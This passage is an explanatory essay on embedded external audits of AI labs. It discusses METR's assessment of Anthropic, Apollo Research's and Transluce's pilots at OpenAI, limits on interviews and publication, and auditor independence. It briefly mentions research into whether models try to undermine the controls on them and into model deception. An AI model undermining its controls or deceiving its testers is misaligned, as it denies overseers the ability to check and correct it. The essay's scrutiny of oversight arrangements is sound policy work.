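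The first assessment under the wider access appeared on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They were studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not searching for hidden concerns, and fifteen interviews would be few for such a search. If 1% of a company's staff knew about a particular problem, fifteen people chosen at random would include one of them only about 14% of the time. An auditor could improve the odds by interviewing everyone who worked on a certain model, as long as the auditor, not the company, chose the interviewees.

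Trade secrets limited what the public could learn from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators said they could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that some evidence is missing, whereas they wouldn't know if an employee had kept quiet about a concern.

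Evaluators can at least avoid leaking secrets by accident. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, gives each unreleased model an animal codename, and lets only the researchers on a project see what its model writes. It also warns staff that calendar entries can reveal confidential information. These precautions protect the lab's information from outsiders, but an employee who criticises a manager also needs the auditor to keep secrets from the lab, and encouraging staff to talk doesn't guarantee that.

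OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as offering assessors "discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work", depending on what each assessment needs. He argues that this falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised on 12 September.

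Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who worked inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Mowshowitz reports that, under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish information from discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

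The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee can be mistaken and publishing an error could do harm. David Kessler's staff at the FDA also confirmed what tobacco informants told them before relying on it, but they didn't have to ask Philip Morris. If Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm a remark that only three people could have made, it may expose the person who made it. Independent confirmation is safer for the employee but requires broad access to records. By early December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), and other researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a firm finding.

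Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the terms of a six-week project on how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. The terms cover models, transcripts and documents, and don't mention interviews with staff. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models that most worried Mills's anonymous sources. Transluce will, however, give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can raise disputes with the committee directly, so a concern could reach the committee without going through executives or becoming public.

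Employees also have to believe that the auditor is independent. METR relies on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free computing credits from them. Anthropic is paying Accenture, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Gyges objects that even METR is too close to Anthropic, because some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Friendships might help a nervous engineer open up, but they could equally deter one whose manager is the auditor's friend.

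Bank supervisors can examine a bank without an invitation. A law could give AI auditors the same power, along with the right safety inspectors have to interview employees in private. Until then, labs could at least tell staff in writing what they may say to an auditor. After Tomek Korbak's disputed dismissal, an OpenAI employee invited to talk to METR has an obvious reason to say as little as possible.
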